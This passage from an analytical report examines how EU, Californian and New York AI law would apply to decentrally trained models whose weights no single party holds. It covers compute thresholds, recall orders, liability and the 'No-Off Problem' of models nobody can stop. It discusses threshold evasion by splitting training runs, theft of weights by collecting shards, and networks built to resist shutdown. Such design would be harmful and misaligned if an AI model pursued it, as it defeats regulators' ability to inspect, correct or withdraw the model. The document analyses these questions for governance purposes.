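These duties apply only to "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's indicative threshold for this category is 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their laws on the most advanced models.

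The Commission suggests estimating an ordinary language model's training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. For Pluralis-8B, 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion is about 2.6 × 10²², roughly a quarter of the lowest threshold and a four-hundredth of the next. The September test of Agora, with 13 billion weights and 62.4 billion tokens, used about 4.9 × 10²¹.

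The table shows two ways to reach each threshold. In the middle columns, Pluralis-8B keeps its size and speed but trains for longer. In the last column, the model and its training data grow together, keeping the run's ratio of about 58 tokens per weight.

| Threshold | Tokens for an 8.6-billion-weight model | Time at 170,000 tokens a second | Size of a model with the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
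| 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | 1.9 trillion | 132 days | 17 billion weights |
| 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 194 trillion | 36 years | 169 billion weights |
| 10²⁶ (California, New York) | 1,940 trillion | 361 years | 535 billion weights |

The same network could have crossed the first threshold by running for a little over four months instead of 40 days. To reach 10²⁵ in 100 days, a network would need about 130 times Agora's throughput, or nearly 14,000 nodes like those in the Pluralis-8B run. People have built much larger networks in return for Bitcoin payments.

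A network can't lower its compute total by dividing the work. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer evades a threshold by splitting one run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer merges or averages weights from several runs, all the computation behind them counts, but a regulator still has to discover that the jobs belonged together. The Commission doesn't count the calculations that Agora's nodes repeat to save memory.

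A developer who expects to cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it, which may be before training starts. According to the Act's preamble, developers know in advance because they have to reserve the hardware. In an open network, nobody reserves the hardware because contributors come and go, but somebody still chooses the model's size and the amount of data, which are enough to estimate the training compute. If the training recipe is public, the Commission can make the estimate itself.

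Both EU thresholds have exceptions. A smaller model can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Pluralis-8B, a modest model with no known public service, would almost certainly create no obligations under these rules at present.

### The duties for systemic-risk models

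The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four additional duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the weights.

An operator like Pluralis could do most of this. A leaderless network could buy black-box tests from an outside company, but deeper testing and repairs would need the owners' agreement. Protecting the infrastructure would be even harder, because the network would run on rented servers and machines in other people's homes, and its security would be only as good as the habits of its most careless owners.

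The Commission's AI Office expects providers to report theft of a model's weights as a serious incident. When a company loses a copy of its weights, that is plainly a theft. In an unextractable network, however, participants download shards all day as part of normal service. The reportable event is the moment when one person completes a coherent set, and possibly only the thief will know that it has happened.

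In the Commission's view, safeguards count towards meeting the duties but can't exempt a model from them. It has already rejected arguments similar to one the designers of such a network might make, that a model nobody can steal doesn't pose a systemic risk.

### Who would receive a recall order?

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, request changes and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to use independent experts for evaluations and to access the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that the draft rules for using this power extended to model weights and hosting infrastructure.

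Nobody in an unextractable network could give the Commission the weights on request, so it could run only black-box tests unless enough owners agreed to assemble a copy in sealed hardware.

The strongest power is in *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, the finished products built on models, where it means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the same meaning applies to models, closing the service would be enough, and the owners could keep every shard on disk and might be able to restart the model later.

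If Pluralis received such an order for a model run like Pluralis-8B, it could comply within minutes by switching off the two ends. A company that had coordinated training but no longer ran any nodes could ask the nodes' owners to stop, take down its website and cancel any credentials it still issued, but the model might keep running. The Act allows fines for intentional or negligent failures to comply. A company that had chosen a design without an off switch would have a poor excuse, but fining it wouldn't stop the model.

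Fines also work poorly against a leaderless network. The network in the earlier example earned $1 million a month, so the maximum fine of €15 million would exceed its annual income. Split equally among 300 node owners, the fine would be €50,000 each, far more than a typical home contributor's machine is worth. But the Commission would first have to identify the owners and show that they were jointly the provider.

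### California and New York

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the nearest equivalents are state laws. The first serious attempt was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and its modified versions, but only those under the developer's control. That limit would have protected developers who published weights, since they couldn't switch off other people's copies.

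Under the same limit, the coordinator of a split network would have needed an off switch at the start of training, when it still had control. Once it had passed every stage to contributors, it could have argued that it had nothing left to shut down. But the bill defined a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, so the contributors might have inherited the duty together.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, dropped the shutdown duty in favour of transparency. It covers anyone who trained or began training a model and who personally used, or intended to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to do so. If 1,000 contributors each supplied a thousandth of the work, the law would cover none of them individually. It would cover the coordinator, or the whole group if a court treated it as one person.

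SB 53 is also much stricter with large developers, meaning those that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

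New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles the Californian law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Revenue is a poor measure of size for a network that passes its income on. If the example network grew thirtyfold, it would earn $360 million a year and still fall below the limit. A court might add the revenue of the contributors' unrelated businesses if it considered the contributors affiliates, but people who merely run nodes in the same network don't control one another in the usual sense. A split model could therefore be as capable as a large company's model but be subject to much lighter legal obligations.

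The reporting deadlines also depend on somebody knowing about the incident, and if a network keeps no logs, its participants might never find out about it.

### Compensating victims

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals more directly with compensating people harmed by a model than these laws, which mainly serve other purposes. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim who suffers injury or property damage can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

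The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but that wouldn't cover a network that sells access. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This rule would help someone harmed by a model with many contributors, provided that the contributors count as manufacturers. A coordinator probably would, but it is much less clear that someone who rents out a graphics card would, unless he deliberately altered his shard and so made a defective component.

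### How courts have treated ownerless software

Courts have already dealt with groups that claim to have no owner. Many blockchain projects are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which people who hold the project's tokens vote on its rules. American courts have been quite willing to let people sue the DAO itself.

In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The platform's founders had transferred it from their company to the DAO and told their community that this would protect it from regulators. The regulator delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023, the judge ruled by default that the DAO was a "person" under the law, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered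 its website shut down. The founders had already settled for $250,000.

The ruling shows that handing software to its users doesn't necessarily put it beyond the law. It is weak authority, though, because no one appeared as a defendant to argue the DAO's side. Summer Mersinger, one of the regulator's commissioners, had objected to its definition of the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted, warning that this would punish people for taking part in decisions. The same objection applies to split models, since a contributor who feared a lawsuit might avoid voting even for a safety repair.

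Two private lawsuits went further and put individual token holders at risk of liability. After hackers stole about $55 million from users of Ooki's predecessor, bZx, some of the victims sued for negligence. In March 2023, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that the token holders were partners in an ordinary business partnership. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a man who had lost money on tokens sued the DAO and its large investors. Another California judge ruled in November 2024 that three of the investors could plausibly be general partners because they had allegedly helped run the DAO. He dismissed the claim against a fourth because the complaint didn't allege enough involvement.

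In California, each general partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a contributor with a 2% share of a network could in theory face a claim for the entire damage. However, both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and neither established that token holders have to pay.

### What Tornado Cash shows about stopping code

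Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes customers' money to hide where it came from. Its core programs are immutable, so even their authors can't change or remove them. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that immutable programs are not property because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

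A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison in 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, use Pertsev's case to separate two problems. Regulators face an "accountability gap" when they can't identify anyone responsible, and an "incapacitation gap" when they can, but punishing that person doesn't stop the system. Tornado Cash, for example, kept running after Pertsev's conviction. Hu and Rong argue that either gap is enough to defeat regulation that works by giving people orders.

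That conclusion is too strong for split models. Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, whose computers would exist without it and can each run the whole program. A split model runs on machines whose owners installed it on purpose, and it stops if all the owners of any one stage switch off their machines. An order to those owners would work, even though an order to the model's inventor might not. Owners can also erase their shards and keep other people away from them, so the appeals court's reasoning about property probably wouldn't protect a split model from sanctions.

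Hu and Rong also cite research that weakens their own example. The sanctions sharply reduced the money flowing through Tornado Cash, because the companies that connect blockchains with the rest of the economy complied. The sanctions did not delete the program, but they made it much less useful to most people.

### Candidates for responsibility

If an operator exists, it is the best choice to answer for the model. It knows how the system works, usually profits from it, and can carry out an order. The main objection is that liability gives it a reason to leave. A company could train a model, earn its share and then step back, as Ooki's founders did. A law could discourage this by keeping the operator liable for the design it launched, even if others later run the nodes.

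The programmers who write the code are easy to find, and only they can build in an off switch before launch. Hu and Rong recommend governing through rules in the software instead of orders to its users. But programmers may have no control once others run the code, and the same program can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Writing training software doesn't make someone a provider under the AI Act, because the provider is whoever develops the model and supplies it. Criminal charges should require more than publishing code, such as evidence that the programmer ran the service or knowingly took a share of illegal income. Otherwise researchers who publish useful tools would risk prosecution for whatever strangers do with them.

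People who hold shares in the model have a stronger claim to its profits, so it seems fair that they should pay for some of its harm. Large holders may also have enough votes to order a repair. The Lido ruling depended on how far each investor took part in running the DAO, which is a sensible way to distinguish between holders. A fund that holds a fifth of the votes and helps choose what the model learns is in a different position from a student who earned a tiny share with a gaming computer. Long's design makes this distinction harder to make because his credentials are both a share of the model and a right to use it, so some holders would just be customers.

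Node owners are the only people who can physically stop an unextractable model, but they are poor candidates for most other duties. The owner of a middle stage can't read the prompts or test the model alone, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible for a harmful answer. The law could instead make him liable only if he keeps running his shard after a valid notice to stop. EU law treats websites similarly, since a site that stores users' content is generally not liable for illegal material until it knows about it. To stop the model, notices would have to reach all the owners of at least one stage, whatever countries they live in.

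Access gateways can see the harmful request, often handle the payment, and tend to be identifiable businesses, like the companies that made the Tornado Cash sanctions effective. The guidelines already assign gateways responsibility in one situation. If a model's developers clearly exclude the EU and another company sells a product built on the model there, that company becomes the model's provider. Gateways can refuse customers and keep logs, but they can't repair the model, and banned customers may get around them.

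No single candidate can do everything the law requires of a provider, so lawmakers may have to divide the duties. The operator or large shareholders could pay for testing and compensation, gateways could keep records and block customers, and node owners could obey stop notices. The risk is that each group can blame the others when something goes wrong.

Another proposal is to create a legal entity that answers to regulators. Hu and Rong discuss the "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that humans own and AI systems operate. They accept that it would give regulators someone to deal with, but object that its owners might take the blame for a system they can't control. A split network could have a similar company with ordinary human directors. The objection would still apply if that company had only a name and a postal address, but it would be much weaker if the company also issued the nodes'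 weekly permits and held enough insurance to pay victims.

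## Is this a new category, neither open-weight nor closed?

Most rules for AI models start from how a developer releases the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has duties because it controls the model, while the rules for open weights account for the developer having given up control. Long argues that protocol learning belongs to neither group. The rules for closed models fit well when a network has an operator, as Pluralis-8B does, so he is mostly wrong about that case. His argument is largely right for an unextractable model without an operator, although no such model exists yet.

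### How release is usually classified

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels of access:

1. **Fully closed:** only the developer can use the model, as with DeepMind's Gopher.
2. **Staged:** the developer releases it in steps, as OpenAI did with four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months.
3. **Hosted:** people use it through a simple interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
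4. **API:** customers' own programs send it requests and can sometimes fine-tune it, as with GPT-3.
5. **Downloadable:** users get the weights but not everything else, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open:** users get the weights, data, code and documentation, as with BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers developed together.

According to Solaiman, more openness makes a model easier for outsiders to audit but its risks harder to control. An unextractable model without an operator has drawbacks of both closed and open models, since outsiders can't inspect it and nobody can easily control it. It also has advantages of both, because its recipe can be public while its weights stay out of reach of people who would strip its safeguards.

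Solaiman also divides a system's releasable components into three groups: the model itself, material for analysing its risks (such as training data and test results), and material for replicating it (such as training code). On the six-level scale, users get the weights before they get all the other components. An unextractable model would reverse that order, because its data and code could be fully open while its users had only hosted or API access. It therefore has no single place on the scale, but that alone doesn't make it a new category, because Solaiman acknowledges that the scale can't capture every combination of components.

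Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that people may be unable to use a model even after its developer releases it. Anyone may download the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, but running it takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. They propose comparing models by the resources people need to use them, how easy they are to use, and how useful the results are to different groups. They compared two open-weight and two closed models this way and found that similar considerations applied to all four.

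On this approach, describing an unextractable model well matters more than giving it its own category. The model might be more accessible than Llama's free weights to a student with a credential and an internet connection, but it would be much less accessible to a researcher who wanted to study its internals.

### Six powers over a model

The table compares four arrangements by who can do what. In the third, morphing prevents contributors from obtaining the full weights, but an operator admits the nodes and stores matching checkpoints of every stage. The operator could therefore assemble the model, which would fall short of Long and colleagues' standard. Pluralis-8B is the nearest real example, though it probably didn't use morphing. The entries for both unextractable models are inferences from the designs.

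| Power | Closed service | Open weights | UPM with an operator | UPM without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The company | Anyone with the hardware | The nodes that the operator admits | Any group of nodes that covers every stage |
| Inspect | The company and auditors it lets in | Anyone with a copy | The operator and auditors it lets in | Each node its own stage, and the whole only if every stage cooperates |
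| Modify | The company, and customers if it offers fine-tuning | Anyone, on their own copy | The operator, if the nodes load its changes | Owners who agree on new weights, though each can alter a shard alone |
| Copy | The company | Anyone | The operator | Nobody, if the design works |
| Price | The company | Each host, for its own service | The operator, or contributors under its rules | The network's rules, and anyone who resells a credential |
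| Withdraw | The company | Practically nobody | The operator, apart from shards that contributors saved | All the owners of at least one stage |

The model with an operator is close to a closed service in every row. In the model without an operator, people must act together to inspect, change or withdraw the whole model. Neither a single company nor the general public has those powers.

### The case for a third paradigm

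Long presents protocol learning as a third paradigm, alongside company models and open weights. In this paradigm, the recipe is public, the weights are secret, and contributors own the model in proportion to the computing they supply. Pluralis calls keeping the weights secret a "single compromise" that preserves "every benefit of open-source".

Solaiman and colleagues list several benefits of running a model on one's own hardware, including privacy for sensitive data, a version that nobody else can change, and freedom to fine-tune. An unextractable model offers its users none of these, though they would still benefit from an open development process.

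Long also claims that protocol learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI compared with today's closed development. He bases this partly on the public recipe and the protected safeguards, which both offer less assurance than he suggests, and partly on concerns about the concentration of power.

Long does not estimate the size of any of these effects or weigh them against the No-Off Problem. He expects networks to train models larger than today's most advanced ones. Even if shared ownership made each model somewhat safer, more capable models could raise the total risk. The companies would presumably keep building their own models, so a network's risks would add to the risks from those models.

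### Does shared ownership spread power?

Long uses AI tutors as an example of concentrated power. If most schools used tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies could influence what students think about contested questions, such as whether it is bad for a few firms to dominate a market. He similarly worries that countries that can't afford to train a leading model would depend on models designed by foreign companies and regulated by foreign governments. In a shared network, a small country could contribute computers in return for part of the ownership and a say in the design.

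But Long accepts that if shares follow computing power, so does control, and he notes that owners of large data centres could join. How much they would dominate depends on the size of the network, as his figures illustrate. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at about 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations a second) in 2020. The 350,000 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could do about 350 exaFLOPS. If Meta had put them all into a network the size of Folding@home, it would have had 99.7% of the computing power. In a network as large as Bitcoin's, measured by electricity use, it would have had about 1.4%.

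Long expects payment to make networks grow towards the size of Bitcoin's. But they would start small, and whoever supplied most of the early computing would get most of the early shares. Pluralis supplied an estimated 56% of the computing power in the middle of the Pluralis-8B run. If shares in the model had been proportional to computing power at that point, Pluralis would have held a majority, and the 176 operators whom Avraham and colleagues thank would have held an average of 0.25% each. This first demonstration shows how ownership could begin, but it is a poor guide to ownership in a mature network.

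A network could limit the votes of large owners only if it could tell participants apart. If nobody could cast more than 1% of the votes, a company with 60% of the computing power could register 60 accounts. To prevent that, someone would have to check identities and decide whom to admit, and that gatekeeper would gain power over the network.

Hu and Rong, writing about decentralised AI in general, give independent reasons for doubt. They report that in decentralised organisations the wealthy often dominate votes, few members take part, and people without tokens have no say. They also warn that when software enforces the rules, power moves to the people who design it. Contributors to Agora could own most of a model and still depend on Pluralis to write the code that counts their votes.

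Pluralis compares the AI industry to the oil industry under Standard Oil. Over thirty years, the price of kerosene fell from 26 to 5 cents a gallon, yet Standard Oil gained a complete monopoly because its deals with the railroads made distribution cheap. Pluralis argues that large technology companies already control the distribution of language models because they can build the models into products that people use every day.

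This analogy also weakens the case for the proposed solution. If power comes from distribution, sharing ownership of a model leaves most of that power with the companies that control distribution. A phone maker could still choose which assistant comes with its phones. Smaller companies would benefit, though, because they could build on a strong model that no rival could take away.

Long also predicts that shared models would weaken the race between AI companies, since participants who pool their computers could outdo any single company. The race might weaken once a network was clearly ahead, but until then the network would be another competitor. Pluralis says it wants to train a giant model that exceeds today's frontier.

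Shared ownership would probably spread revenue more widely than control. Public companies already work this way, with many shareholders but few decision-makers. A contributor with a small share would still have more influence than a customer of a closed service, who has no vote.

### Is it a closed model or a consortium?

Independent work on Long's proposal is scarce. Hu and Rong adopt his No-Off Problem as the central governance risk of decentralised training, but they don't examine whether protocol learning is a third paradigm. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, writes about a different kind of decentralised AI, open models that people run on their own computers, out of regulators' sight. Sokhansanj proposes sharing oversight among several centres of authority and protecting some parties from liability. Those ideas might also help with split models, but the problem is almost the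 opposite, since each user of a local model fully controls a copy and nobody fully controls an unextractable model.

Either of two simpler ways to classify such a model could make a new category unnecessary. No critic appears to have published them as objections to Long, so the arguments here are inferences from his description and from existing law.

One option is to classify a model whose weights no single party holds as a closed model with many hosts. Long writes that people with credentials would use the model much as they use today's APIs. Long and colleagues build their design around "excludability", the economists' term for being able to keep out people who don't pay, which closed companies also rely on. The description is accurate for customers, so rules about what a seller must tell them could apply unchanged. But it doesn't fit the hosts, because the law can order a closed company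 to repair or withdraw its model only if the company is able to, and no single host can do either here.

The second option is to call a split model a consortium or a decentralised organisation. Companies often build things together under a contract that names the members and a manager, and courts have let people sue groups of token holders. This reading is more convincing because it accounts for the shared ownership. Hu and Rong include organisations run by token votes among the arrangements in which people can still collectively override a system, as they could with a split model.

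Hu and Rong describe decentralised AI as a stack of six layers: weights, training, computing, the software that turns a model into an agent, identity and ownership. An unextractable model without an operator would be highly decentralised in its training, computing and ownership. Their scale for weights runs from models that a company keeps secret to copies that anyone can change, and it doesn't include a model that is secret even from its owners. A consortium can usually hand over what it owns, but the owners of such a model couldn't hand over its weights. The law on consortia and decentralised organisations can help decide who owns the model and who should pay for its harm, but it doesn't give an inspector a way to examine the weights.

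### Where existing rules give the wrong answer

A new category is worth having if the rules for closed models and open weights both give wrong or empty results, as they often do for a model that has no operator and whose weights can't be extracted.

To audit a closed model, a regulator can order the company to let inspectors examine the weights, and if the weights are open, inspectors can download them. Neither works when no single party holds all the weights, so a useful rule would require the network to build in access for inspectors before launch.

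A regulator can tell a closed company to correct a fault in its model, but no participant in the network could carry out that order alone. Rules for open weights have to assume that any user can remove the safeguards. That overstates what outsiders can do to the network's model and misses the risk from insiders, who can alter a part of it that everyone else's requests pass through. The network needs rules for approving repairs and for checking that the nodes have adopted them.

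Recall rules for closed models depend on an owner who can comply, but here no single party holds all the weights. Treating the model as open-weight would mean giving up on recall too early, because all the owners of one stage could withdraw that stage. A regulator therefore needs a way to find and reach them.

The results are better for **responsibility**. Under existing law, plaintiffs can often find a coordinator or a group to sue, though this is untested for split models. The law lacks a good way to match each duty with someone who can perform it, which calls for changing the existing rules more than for creating a new category.

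An operator changes these answers, but how much depends on what it controls. It may control admission or checkpoints without controlling both. The table covers an operator that controls only one of them, in a network that morphs its weights.

| Issue | Operator controls only admission | Operator has only matching checkpoints of every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | It can give an auditor a node in every stage | It can assemble a copy for the auditor |
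| Modification | It can exclude nodes that refuse a repair | It can repair a copy but can't make the nodes use it |
| Recall | It can refuse newcomers and let credentials expire, but saved shards remain | It can't stop the nodes, and has a further copy to erase |
| Responsibility | It can fairly answer for who takes part and for obeying a stop order | It can fairly answer for testing the model, but not for keeping it under control |

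Checkpoints are most useful for inspecting the model, while stopping it depends mostly on controlling which nodes are admitted. An operator with only checkpoints would also have trouble delivering a repair, because its copy would stop fitting the nodes' shards at or soon after the next morphing step. The nodes would therefore have to replace every stage at once.

Admission control also helps the operator monitor the nodes. In Agora, a monitoring program compared the nodes online with the admission records and checked that each node was serving its assigned stage. Pluralis had both admission control and checkpoints, so the rules for closed models would have worked for all four questions about Pluralis-8B.

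The new category would therefore be narrow, covering only models that no single party can assemble, inspect or stop. It would matter only if those models were capable enough to be dangerous. But if the law regulated them more lightly because nobody controlled them, companies would have a reason to give up control, or to pretend that they had.

Basing duties on the powers to inspect, repair and withdraw a model would be safer than basing them on the model's category. Before launch, the developers would have to show who would hold each power, and build a joint procedure for any power that no single party would hold. The stricter duties would then depend on which of these things the network could not do, whatever its developers called it.

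Hu and Rong propose writing rules into the software, which might be a way to enforce such a procedure. They describe ERC-8183, a draft standard for payments between AI agents on Ethereum that releases money only after an evaluator approves the work. A split network could likewise withhold contributors' income until an evaluator confirmed that the current version had passed its safety tests. The draft standard is not yet widely used, and Hu and Rong concede that systems can move to places with looser rules. A large enough group of contributors could also split off and sell an untested version without the payment rule.
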